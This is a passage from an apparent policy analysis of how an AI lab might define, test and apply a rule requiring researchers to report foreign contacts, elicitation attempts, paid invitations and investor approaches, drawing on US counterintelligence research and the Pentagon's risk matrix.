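A lab has to decide whether to exempt whole kinds of contact, such as conference conversations, or only contacts it already knows about. A broad exemption removes most of the paperwork and gives researchers clear permission to talk to strangers. But a spy can approach researchers through exempt contacts, and the security team can't notice from reports that one stranger has talked to five researchers. The project log is a compromise for longer collaborations, because it gives the lab a record of the partner without anyone having to file a report.

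The exemption for job searches is the riskiest. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family spent months recruiting an OpenAI engineer for a job, and part 1 would probably have exempted those messages. But without it, many employees would hide their job searches, and once they had broken the rule for an innocent reason, they might take the rest of it less seriously.

### Which relationships to declare

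Part 2 is about leverage, and the main choice is whether to list countries, institutions, or neither. The argument for listing countries is that a government can most easily threaten people where its own police operate. A country list also spares employees from judging which governments make such threats. But it singles out staff who grew up in the listed countries, and an intelligence service can send someone from elsewhere.

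Affiliations are easier to check, but a spy can claim a harmless one, and a long list of them would cover many ordinary academics. Using neither list would be fairest, but the lab would then have to ask everyone about relatives in every country or accept that it won't know who is exposed to pressure.

The illustrative definition covers conduct without using a list, covers relationships based on affiliations, and uses a country list only for close relatives of the few people with the most sensitive access. The country list applies to where a relative lives because a mother within reach of a hostile government may be at risk whatever passport she holds. US law prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin, so a lab's lawyers would have to check even this limited use of a country list.

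The six-month threshold is arbitrary, but employees can check a date more easily than they can interpret "enduring". A shorter period would reveal slow recruitment sooner, but it would also produce more declarations about people who soon drift out of touch. Part 2 can use the longer period because part 3 is meant to catch approaches. Living together is an exception to the six-month threshold because a new partner can gain influence in weeks.

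The lab must also decide whether duties should increase with access to secrets. Just Security notes that the US government already grades jobs by the damage their holders could do, and that the SL5 Standard, a proposed security standard for AI labs, would grade vetting similarly. Grading duties by access spares most staff the most intrusive questions. But algorithmic insights spread by conversation, so people without formal access may know them too. Parts 1 and 3 are therefore the same for everyone, and only the duty to declare relatives depends on access.

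An intelligence service would have reason to steal a register of those relatives, since it would show who can access the weights and whom to threaten. The lab would have to guard it closely and delete entries when staff move to other work.

### Which conduct to report, and how soon

Part 3 depends on what "unpublished information" means. If it means everything the lab hasn't published, the rule is simple but covers much of what people say at a poster session, including opinions and small practical tips. A narrow list of what counts is easier to follow but will miss something, particularly in a field where the results of a failed experiment may become secret within a month.

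A reasonable middle course is a one-page list of categories, such as model weights, code, training methods, results of unpublished experiments (including failures), plans for unreleased models, and security arrangements. Each research team could add examples of what its members may and may not discuss. The examples need some care, because naming a method that failed would reveal the failure to everyone who reads the page.

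The trigger for repeated requests has a drawback too, because it misses anyone who gets an answer the first time they ask. The definition therefore also covers researchers who realise they have said too much. If a single question were enough to require a report, researchers would be filing one after every poster session.

A short deadline helps the security team warn colleagues while a stranger is still in town, but a longer one gives people at a conference time to think and means fewer of them will report late without intending to hide anything. A deadline of one day or five would hardly have made a difference in Zheng's case, since he had about two months between the first message and the trip. In the gym case, the lunch could have been the next day. Requiring the report before the next meeting works for both cases, and a limit of two working days covers people who never expect to see the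 person again.

The form can be short. Under ODNI's directive, cleared staff who report attempted elicitation give the date, the names, the method of contact, any electronic address, the information sought and the background. They do not have to give citizenship, which is required in reports of continuing associations. A lab could copy the elicitation list almost unchanged.

The lab has to decide whether its advice line keeps records. Employees will call more readily if the lab keeps no record of the call, but without records the security team can't connect two odd stories about the same stranger. The lab could record the stranger's details and leave out the caller's name unless the caller agrees to include it. During a conference in Sydney, someone would also have to answer the line during Sydney's working hours.

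### What employees say they would report

The most relevant research comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which studies personnel security for the Pentagon. In *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) examined why cleared employees so rarely reported worrying behaviour by colleagues. They interviewed 45 security and management officials at 20 agencies and held six focus groups, with 20 supervisors and 19 other employees, at two military installations and an intelligence agency.

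Participants said they would report an obvious breach of security, and most thought the duty to report was reasonable. They hesitated to report a colleague's drinking, debts or marital trouble, because they couldn't see the connection with espionage and feared ruining the colleague's career. One employee said, "You can't ask people to do something if you don't define it." The rules called for information of "potentially serious security significance" without explaining what that was.

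Wood and Marshall-Mies also cite a 1992 survey of 13,432 federal employees that supports the same conclusion. Only 23 employees had seen someone take a bribe or kickback, but 78% of them reported it, compared with 35% of the 281 who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit.

They recommended that the department issue a short list of serious behaviours, with scenarios for each, after ordinary employees had reviewed it. Supervisors and other employees both disliked computer training. The supervisors wanted to return to live briefings for everyone, while the other employees preferred to discuss examples in small groups. These employees also complained that they got no feedback on reports. They wanted the security office to acknowledge a report and eventually tell them the outcome, and one said that not knowing it was bad for morale.

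PERSEREC produced such a list in 2005, called *Counterintelligence Reporting Essentials* (CORE). The accompanying study, Wood, Crawford and Lang's *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, compared the government's overlapping policies on reporting. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* still recommends CORE to companies and universities, explaining that rules requiring judgement often lead to indecision or silence and that the behaviours on the list "require little or no speculation". HSToday, a homeland security news site, describes CORE's examples as "clear violations".

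The government did not apply this advice everywhere. ODNI's directive, which took effect 12 years after CORE, still requires cleared staff to report alcohol abuse and some suspected mental health problems among their colleagues.

This research should be applied to contacts with caution, for two reasons. First, it concerns reports on colleagues, and people may be less reluctant to report a pushy stranger, though perhaps not an old friend. Second, it relies on what people said would help. Nobody appears to have given some employees a short list and others a vague rule, then compared how many reports each group made.

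A later study is less encouraging about clear rules. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) checked whether events recorded in other Defense Department databases, such as arrests and positive drug tests, also appeared in the personnel security system. Between 65% and 99% had no matching entry, depending on the kind of event and how much time the study allowed between event and report. For positive drug tests, the figure was 91% to 98%.

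These events needed little interpretation, so vague wording can't be the whole explanation. Some witnesses may have told a commander or another official responsible for entering reports, who then didn't pass the information on. Dickerhoof and colleagues recommended feeding such records into the security system automatically. A lab can do the same with its project log and travel bookings, so that staff can concentrate on reporting conversations that no database records.

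Penalties might increase reporting, and some experts whom PERSEREC (2019) interviewed thought the Department of Defense held too few people accountable. The department's directive on counterintelligence reporting, excerpted in the blog post *U.S. DoD Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)*, lists some matters that staff can be punished for not reporting and others that are only reportable. For example, staff can be punished for failing to report an attempt to put someone under obligation with gifts or money, but not solely for failing to report a colleague's unexplained wealth.

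That distinction is useful, but the department's punishable list includes requests for information "that make an individual suspicious", so an employee's liability depends on whether they felt suspicious. A lab could limit penalties to people who knowingly conceal something on the part 3 list, and promise not to punish honest mistakes or calls to the advice line. Harsher penalties could encourage defensive reports like those that banks file.

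### Do staff read the rule the same way?

A lab could first test the definition on paper. For example, 120 employees could each read 40 short scenarios and decide whether to report, declare, do nothing or call the advice line. Half of them, chosen at random, would use the illustrative definition, and the other half would use only the rule "report anything suspicious". Comparing the two groups' decisions would show whether the longer text is any better.

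Twenty scenarios should be close to a boundary. In one, a professor who has written about research methods for a year asks about an unreleased model. In another, a recruiter wants a sample of unpublished code. If a share p of the staff would report a scenario, the chance that two randomly chosen employees agree about reporting it is p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% if nine in ten would report it and 50% if the staff are evenly split.

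Agreement can look high by luck. If employees reported one scenario in ten at random, any two of them would still agree 82% of the time. A standard correction is the statistic kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce 82% agreement, an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. The lab should also compare employees' answers with what the rule's drafters intended, since employees can agree on the wrong answer.

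The other 20 scenarios should be ordinary contacts, which volunteers could supply from their own past month with the names removed. The lab can use these to estimate how many false reports to expect. Sixty employees judging 20 ordinary contacts make 1,200 decisions. The lab should see two or three false reports if employees would report 0.2% of ordinary contacts, and about 24 if they would report 2%. The investigators' workload depends heavily on that rate.

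Scenarios measure whether people understand a rule, but people may behave differently in practice. Coworkers rarely report each other, yet in a survey that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, four-fifths of the public said they would report a coworker who broke security rules, although half of those would first ask the coworker to stop.

### Staged approaches and dropped collaborations

The lab could stage approaches to test whether researchers report them. An actor might email a researcher to offer a paid lecture at an invented institute, or phone posing as a consultant and ask a second time for something unpublished. The lab would then count how many researchers report the actor within two working days.

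A small trial gives only a rough estimate of how often researchers report contacts. If they report 20 of 30 staged approaches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. If they report 67 of 100, the range narrows to 57% to 75%.

Tests that deceive employees need limits. The lab should announce that tests will happen, though not when, and explain each one afterwards. Actors should work under a confidentiality agreement and stop before anyone reveals a secret. They should never use romance, threats or an employee's family background. The lab should not penalize anyone for failing, and managers should see only totals.

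The announcement will still make people more alert, so the result probably overstates how many real approaches they would report. Tests at conferences might also lead researchers to distrust every friendly stranger, which is a good reason to test only by email and telephone.

The lab can also check reporting without deceiving anyone, by adapting the method that Dickerhoof and colleagues used. It could find its researchers' outside talks in conference programmes and on university websites, check the hosts' public pages or ask the researchers which talks included paid travel, and count how many of those had been reported.

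Finally, the lab needs to know how much the rule has discouraged collaboration. It could introduce the rule for half its researchers first and survey both halves beforehand and again six months later, asking about coauthors, follow-up conversations and declined invitations. Someone outside the security team should run the survey, and answers should be anonymous.

Comparing counts of foreign coauthors would probably miss a fall of less than about one-eighth, even if all 2,000 researchers at the hypothetical lab answered the survey. This assumes that researchers average four foreign coauthors a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) of four. The survey should also ask directly whether researchers dropped or avoided useful contacts because of the rule. People may misremember their reasons, but this question can detect a much smaller effect.

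| Test | Sample pass mark | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary scenarios | Kappa of at least 0.6 | Staff reading the rule differently |
| Ordinary contacts | Staff would report at most 0.5% | Too many false reports |
| Staged approaches | Staff report at least two-thirds in time | Missed approaches |
| Survey | At most 5% of researchers dropped or avoided a useful contact because of the rule | Lost scientific exchange |

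These pass marks are judgements, and no study supports the exact numbers. At 0.5%, the hypothetical lab would receive about 600 false reports a year, which would take about 300 hours at half an hour each. A lab with more investigators could accept more false reports. In a 2021 survey, 16% of scientists had cut short collaborations involving China. A 5% limit is well below that, but those scientists faced the threat of prosecution, so a contact rule ought to lead far fewer to do the same.

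A change that helps the definition meet one pass mark can also make it miss another. Adding "asks specific questions about your work" to part 3 might raise the share of staged approaches that people report, but the definition would then almost certainly fail the test on ordinary contacts. If the wording fails, the lab should find the scenarios that people disagreed on and rewrite the relevant items before concluding that the training is at fault.

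### Would a published list help spies?

A spy who has read part 3 would know to ask only once, offer no money and pose as a recruiter. This is a serious objection, because the exemption for job searches makes recruiting an obvious disguise. Keeping the list internal wouldn't solve the problem, because thousands of employees would have to read it and a capable intelligence service could probably get a copy.

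But such a service would already know much of what is on the list. The Pentagon's tables of reportable behaviour are public, and so is the Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), a guide to warning signs and countermeasures for staff and contractors. Secrecy also causes problems, as diplomats found with the State Department's classified country list.

Spies who avoid the listed conduct also make their own work harder. If they can't pay, press for an answer or ask for secrecy, they have to rely on charm and patience, and will get less from a researcher who is even slightly careful. The exception is skilled elicitation over a single lunch, which the list was never likely to catch.

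Whether a clear list helps the lab depends on how many more approaches researchers would report with it and how many of those spies could disguise after reading it. Suppose researchers at the hypothetical lab would report three of its 12 approaches a year under a vague rule and eight under a clear list. Spies who had read the list would have to disguise more than five of those eight before the lab was worse off. Both figures are assumptions, but the lab could get better estimates by staging approaches, especially if some of the actors had read the list and were trying to get around it.

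The lab can tell staff what to report without revealing how investigators check a stranger's identity, which names the team is watching for, or which cover stories it has seen recently. The team can describe new cover stories in small briefings that it updates often, and the advice line will take calls about behaviour the list doesn't cover.

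## How would that definition treat coauthors, conference conversations, classmates and investors?

Under the illustrative definition, researchers would not have to report most coauthors, conference conversations or investor meetings in an ordinary year. The definition handles requests for code and offers of money well, because part 3 lists them regardless of who makes them, but it is less suited to a single question from an old friend or an investor's offer to fund a researcher's own start-up. The people in the examples below are fictional, except those in named sources.

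### Coauthors the lab already knows about

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco spends eight months writing a paper on safety testing with a professor in Beijing. The project is in the lab's log, and the lab approves the paper before the coauthors submit it. She has nothing to report, because part 1 exempts work with outside partners on a logged project.

The lab loses little by not requiring a contact report here, because whoever approves the paper already sees every author's name and employer on the first page, and a report would mostly repeat them. It could add how the two met and who suggested the project, but those details rarely matter. It could also add what else the professor has asked for and whether he has offered her a trip. These can matter a great deal, but part 3 already requires a report if he offers paid travel or asks for files he has no right to.

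But a lab that first sees the authors' names when it approves a finished paper learns about the professor after months of shared drafts, and it may never learn about him if the project fails. The exemption therefore works only if researchers log a project before they start sharing anything.

If the professor asks her to send the code that the lab uses to train its unreleased models, she must report the request, even if it is his first and she doesn't suspect him of anything. He may not know that the code is secret, in which case the security team can just tell her to decline.

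A borderline case arises if, two weeks before the deadline, the professor adds an author the researcher has never met, from a university on the lab's list. He has done nothing in part 3, and she has no relationship with him to declare under part 2. But his name isn't in the log, so it isn't clear that the exemption covers him. The simplest solution is for her to add it, and the definition should require researchers to keep the names in the log up to date.

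### How the Pentagon judges coauthors

The Pentagon has to make similar judgements when it funds university research. It uses a decision matrix, a table that sorts an applicant's foreign ties by risk. According to Northwestern University, the department has updated the matrix every year since 2023 and released the current version on 9 March 2026. In that version, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, treats joint work as follows.

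| What the applicant has done | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Worked with foreign researchers, with none of the matrix's risk factors | No mitigation needed |
| Published in the past five years with someone affiliated with a listed entity | Mitigation required, but not a reason to reject the proposal |
| Published in the past five years with someone in a "malign" foreign talent programme | Mitigation required, but not a reason to reject the proposal |
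| Applied for a patent in the past five years with someone affiliated with a listed entity | Mitigation required |
| Proposed to carry out the new project with a listed entity or its employees | No funding, though an official can waive part of this ban for individual university grants |

Mitigation means action to reduce the risk, and officials decide case by case what it should be. A talent programme counts as malign if, among other things, it pays researchers to hand over an employer's unpublished information without permission or requires them to hide their participation. Part 3 of the illustrative definition covers similar conduct.

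The department treats an old paper with someone at a listed institution as a manageable risk, but a new project with the same institution as a reason to withhold funding. A lab could make the same distinction by checking its partners' institutions when a project starts, rather than asking researchers to report every past coauthor.

The matrix now draws on 13 government lists, up from four, according to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix*. One is the Pentagon's July 2026 list of 130 institutions, all in China, Russia or Iran, according to the announcement carried by Spotter Up (2026). Others cover chip makers, telecommunications equipment and companies linked to forced labour. Researchers can't be expected to check every new acquaintance against 13 lists, but software can compare the lists with a project log in seconds.

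Software can also repeat the check whenever a list changes. The matrix seems to apply the lists as they stand when officials review a proposal, so a paper from 2023 can become a problem if the government adds the coauthor's university to a list in 2026, which no one could have learned from a contact report filed in 2023.

A lab that takes no Pentagon research money doesn't have to follow the matrix, but its partners may have to. If a lab researcher brings someone from a listed institute onto a paper with an American professor, the professor may need mitigation for any Pentagon proposal in the next five years, and would surely want to know this before the paper comes out. The matrix's wording on coauthors covers science and engineering journals but leaves out conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work. Officials may well count conference papers anyway.

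### Why a published paper is safe to discuss and a follow-up may not be

American export rules apply to knowledge as well as goods, and they can apply when a researcher in California tells a foreign visitor how something works. Published science is largely exempt. The rules do not cover technology that comes from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and broadly share results of that kind, and if the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The intention to publish is enough even if no journal ever accepts the paper, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

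Suppose a visitor from Shenzhen reads a poster about a training method. A week later he emails to ask whether the lab used the method in its unreleased model, and what went wrong at full scale. The exclusion covers the poster but not the answer to his email, because the lab has decided to keep those results secret. That decision makes the technology subject to the export rules if it is of a kind they cover.

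Even then, the researcher may not need a licence, since that depends on the technology, the recipient and the destination. But she can't work this out while typing a reply, and answering by phone wouldn't help. An older version of the rules, reproduced in a handout from COGR, an association of research universities, listed "oral exchanges of information" as a way of releasing technology (COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001)). More recently, ODNI's *Secure Innovation* warned technology companies that sharing critical technical knowledge may require an export licence.

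Drafts are less straightforward. The exclusion applies to the extent that researchers are free to publish, and a lab that checks papers for its own secrets restricts that freedom. The regulation allows some reviews before publication, such as a short delay to protect a patent or a sponsor's check that a paper doesn't reveal information the sponsor supplied. Neither clearly covers a lab looking for secrets that its own researchers discovered. The results qualify for the exclusion once the lab lifts its restrictions, but a researcher might send an early draft to Beijing before then. The lab's lawyers should therefore look at a project when it enters the log.

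A lab that agrees to exclude foreigners from a project as a precaution could lose legal protection for work it meant to publish. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that the fundamental research exclusion doesn't apply if they have accepted citizenship-based limits on who may join the research team.

Export law depends on what a researcher reveals and to whom, while part 3 depends mostly on what the other person does. A conversation can therefore be exempt from reporting and still break the law, for example if a researcher describes a controlled technique to a friend from Shanghai who never asked about it. Part 3 would require her to report this once she realised what she had done. A lab should tell its staff that an exemption from reporting doesn't give them permission to share anything.

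### Is one probing question enough?

Suppose a stranger from Seoul spends 40 minutes at a researcher's poster. He asks how she chose the data, why one result looks odd and whether she expects the method to work on larger models. The conversation is exempt, however detailed his questions about the paper become, because she came to the conference to answer them. She has to be careful with the last question because she may know the answer from unpublished experiments, but it is a natural thing to ask.

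Suppose instead that he asks whether the lab's next model uses the method. She says she can't discuss that, and he changes the subject. Two days later he asks again in a message to her private number. She must now report him before she replies, and within two working days.

A first question about unreleased work would not be enough to make a contact reportable. Anyone who follows AI would like to know what is in the next model, and most people who ask will accept a refusal. The hypothetical lab's 2,000 researchers each talk to about 60 new people a year at the two big conferences, or 120,000 conversations in total. If one person in ten asks about something unreleased, a rule that counted every first question would produce 12,000 reports. If one in 20 of those people asks again after a refusal, the definition would produce 600. Both shares are guesses, but a small team could handle 600 reports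 at half an hour each.

A single question can still deserve attention, in three situations:

- The person asks for files, code or access. Part 3 covers this from the first request.
- The researcher answers and then realises that the answer was secret. Part 3 covers this too.
- The question contains something that an outsider shouldn't know, such as the internal code name of a project. Nothing in part 3 covers this, though it suggests that someone has already leaked.

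The last item would be easy to add and should produce few false reports, as long as the code name hasn't already appeared in the press.

Private follow-up messages are harder to judge. Suppose a doctoral student writes to the researcher five times in six weeks. He starts with the paper, then asks about the lab's data, the size of its next model and a method it may have dropped. She politely avoids each of the last three questions, and he never asks the same one twice. The definition could be read to mean that he asked "again" after she "declined", since each of those three questions is a request for unpublished information. But a researcher could easily think that only a repeat of the same question counts, or that "I'm not sure I can say much about that" isn't a refusal.

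The lab should settle both points with an example in which a new question about unpublished work counts as asking again and avoiding an answer counts as declining. The student would then be reportable after his second question about unpublished work. He may only be looking for a thesis topic, and the security team could quickly find out whether he is a real student. The number of messages should not matter by itself, because a student who sent 20 emails about the published paper would have done nothing unusual.

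The definition would still miss a skilled elicitor who asks no questions but makes a false claim and waits for the researcher to correct it, unless she later noticed that she had told him something and reported it.

### Old classmates and their new jobs

If every relationship that had lasted six months had to be declared, the hypothetical researcher would have to declare all ten of her old classmates and friends abroad. For 2,000 researchers, that would mean 20,000 declarations, many about people who work in banks, shops or schools. Part 2 therefore also depends on the other person's employer. If only two of the ten friends worked for a foreign government, a rival AI company or a listed institution, the total would fall to 4,000. Two is a guess, and researchers who grew up abroad would probably have more such friends than their colleagues.

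A researcher might have a friend who has taught physics at a public university in Chengdu for 12 years. The two women talk about their families every week and stay at each other's homes. The definition doesn't count public universities as part of a government, so the researcher clearly wouldn't have to declare the friendship unless this university is on the lab's list.

What matters more is a change in the friend's job or behaviour. The table shows how the definition would treat several changes.

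| What changes | What the researcher must do |
|---|---|
| The friend joins a rival AI company | Declare the friendship once |
| The friend joins a foreign ministry | Declare the friendship once |
| The friend takes a job at a state-owned phone company | Unclear |
| The friend starts a doctorate at a listed university | Unclear |
| The friend offers a fee and flights for a talk | Report it within two working days, unless the lab has approved the host |
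| The friend asks once about an unreleased model | Nothing |
| The friend asks again after a refusal | Report it within two working days |

The paid talk is the clearest reportable case. An invitation like the one that took David Zheng to Nanjing would be more persuasive from an old friend than from a stranger on LinkedIn. The friend may not know who is behind it, so the researcher can report the offer without accusing her. If the host is an ordinary university, the security team can approve the trip.

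The job at the phone company is borderline. The state owns the company, but few people would say that an engineer who repairs its network works for the government. The Pentagon's matrix has a term for such employers, "foreign government-connected entity", which covers any organisation that a foreign government owns or operates, directly or indirectly. Adopting the term would remove the doubt, but a lab's researchers would then have to report many friends in countries with large state-owned industries. Using it only for defence, telecommunications and AI companies might be a tolerable compromise.

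The doctoral student would not count as affiliated under the matrix, whose definition of affiliation includes postdocs and visiting or honorary posts but not students. A lab that copied this definition would spare researchers from declaring friends who are still studying, but it could miss someone like Xu Yanjun's agent in Chicago, who was a student.

One fair objection to considering employers is that they may make no difference to a friend's exposure. *Secure Innovation* points out that Chinese intelligence agencies can compel any person or organisation to help them, and that the law doesn't allow a refusal, so a friend at a private start-up in Shanghai would be as exposed as one at a ministry. But if a lab acted on this objection, every friend in China would be reportable, and the rule would again depend mainly on where people live. Part 2 is a guess about which friends an agency would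 find most useful. For the others, the lab has to rely on part 3.

Part 2 also lacks a reporting deadline. If a researcher learns from a social media post in March that her friend changed jobs the previous summer, it is unclear whether she has already broken the rule. The lab could give staff 30 days to report a change after they learn of it, send a yearly reminder, and make clear that staff have no duty to monitor their friends' careers.

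### Foreign states as shareholders

Sovereign funds, which invest a state's money, now own small stakes in several leading labs. Fortune (2026) lists funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's investors.

| Fund | State | Investments in AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| GIC | Singapore | More than $4.5 billion in Anthropic over three rounds, for about 1% of the company after its listing |
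| Temasek | Singapore | Joined Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Invested in Anthropic over several rounds and at its listing, co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI, and joined a $20 billion round for xAI |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Joined Anthropic's $65 billion round |

The figures for GIC come from Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article. GIC (2026) names Temasek among the investors in the May round that GIC helped lead. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports the Qatari investment.

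*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake at the close on 19 November, the first day of trading, but doesn't give the size of the stake. Anthropic was then worth just under $1.8 trillion, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026), so MGX must own more than 1% of the company.

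These stakes are small compared with those of the American technology companies. Amazon was due to hold 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after the listing, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

A fund from a friendly state can still cause concern. G42, an Emirati AI company, is one of MGX's founding partners. *To Beat China, America Must Balance AI Innovation with National Security*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argued that G42 kept close ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies that the US government had blacklisted. It also said Microsoft had narrowed its agreement with G42 after scrutiny from Congress. This is one critic's view, and it isn't evidence that anyone at MGX has sought a lab's secrets. But it shows why a lab can't judge investors only by whether their home countries are friendly.

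Before Anthropic listed its shares, it could choose its investors and question each one. Now anyone can buy shares on the stock exchange, so the company can't vet all its owners. Securities rules also restrict listed companies from giving important information to only some investors. A shareholder therefore has less excuse to ask privately about an unreleased model than a prospective investor in a private company, who can present the question as due diligence (the checks investors make before committing money).

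The listing probably also means more offers of money. Investors in listed companies often pay to talk to people who know the industry, and Anthropic researchers are now obvious people to call. Most of these investors will want a trading advantage and have no connection to a foreign government. Part 3 would make every offer of payment reportable, which lowers the precision of that item. The lab would want many of these reports anyway, because a researcher who tells an investor about an unreleased model may break insider trading law.

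### The investor-relations team and the private message

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, and three other US government bodies issued a bulletin about foreign investors in July 2024 (ODNI's *NCSC and Partners Warn U.S. Emerging Technology Startups*, 2024). The bulletin warns that some investors ask for proprietary data as part of due diligence and then withdraw. In its example, a British company began transferring technology to a Chinese buyer as part of a takeover, but the buyer abandoned the deal and left the company facing bankruptcy (ODNI's *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors*).

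The bulletin advises companies to check who owns an investor and where the money comes from. It also advises them to decide before negotiations what they will share, and to agree on how to respond if an investor wants more than other investors get. These are jobs for executives and lawyers. A researcher can't find out who owns or finances a fund, but she can follow a simple instruction to send every investor's question to the investor-relations team.

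Suppose the team invites an analyst from a sovereign fund to the lab and asks a researcher to explain a published paper. A colleague from investor relations sits in. The researcher has nothing to report, because the lab already knows who came and what they discussed. If the analyst asks about an unreleased model, the colleague can decline to answer on her behalf.

A month later, the analyst writes to the researcher's personal account and offers her $2,000 for an hour's conversation about progress on the next model. She must report this even if he really is an analyst at a shareholder, because owning 1% of a company doesn't entitle a fund to private technical briefings from the company's staff. If he had asked the same question without offering money, she wouldn't have had to report the first message, but the lab's instruction would still have required her to pass it to investor relations.

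The investor is the borderline case. A venture capitalist in Palo Alto tells her she should leave the lab and start a company, and offers to invest $20 million. Over several meetings he asks what she would build, why it would work and what the big labs are getting wrong. Part 1 exempts looking for another job, which arguably includes founding a company. Part 3 covers money for "advice, a talk or a paper", but not an investment. She would have to report him only if he kept asking for unpublished information after she declined, and if she wants the investment, she has a strong reason not to decline.

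The bulletin gives some reason to worry about such offers. It cites the head of an American start-up who told Congress that some Chinese venture capital firms may pay employees of American start-ups to obtain technology, then fund competitors in China. It also warns that foreign investors can route money through American intermediaries, so the man in Palo Alto may not appear to be foreign. In 2025 ODNI added a warning about international pitch competitions, where founders present ideas to investors, if the organisers have links to the Chinese government or Communist Party.

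But most investors who make such offers are genuine, and AI researchers often leave to found companies. A duty to report every conversation about a start-up would fail, as would a duty to report job interviews, because people would hide them. A better addition to part 3 would be narrower and have staff report any investor who asks, even once, how their current employer's unreleased systems work. An honest investor has little need to ask this, and should worry about funding a company that would face a trade secrets lawsuit from the start.

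### The case that fits worst

The definition works worst for former classmates. A sudden question about secret work is one of the clearest warning signs from an old friend, but the definition doesn't cover the first such question. Only the researcher can tell that it marks a change in the friendship.

Adding an item for this would be difficult. Many old classmates work in AI and talk about it constantly, so a question from them about a new model would not be unusual. An item on "unusual questions from friends" would bring back the vague wording that the definition is meant to avoid. It would also burden researchers who studied abroad the most, because they would have to report friends for asking questions that a stranger could ask without being reported.

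The researcher also has more reason to keep quiet about a friend than about a stranger, because she may fear that a report would harm the friend. *Secure Innovation* advises companies to handle employees' concerns without blame and to tell them what happened as a result. That would help with her fears for herself but not for the friend. The lab could let her tell the advice line what the friend asked without naming the friend, and the security team could ask for the name only if it saw a real reason for concern. Some researchers would refuse to give it, but the lab would still know what someone had wanted to find out.
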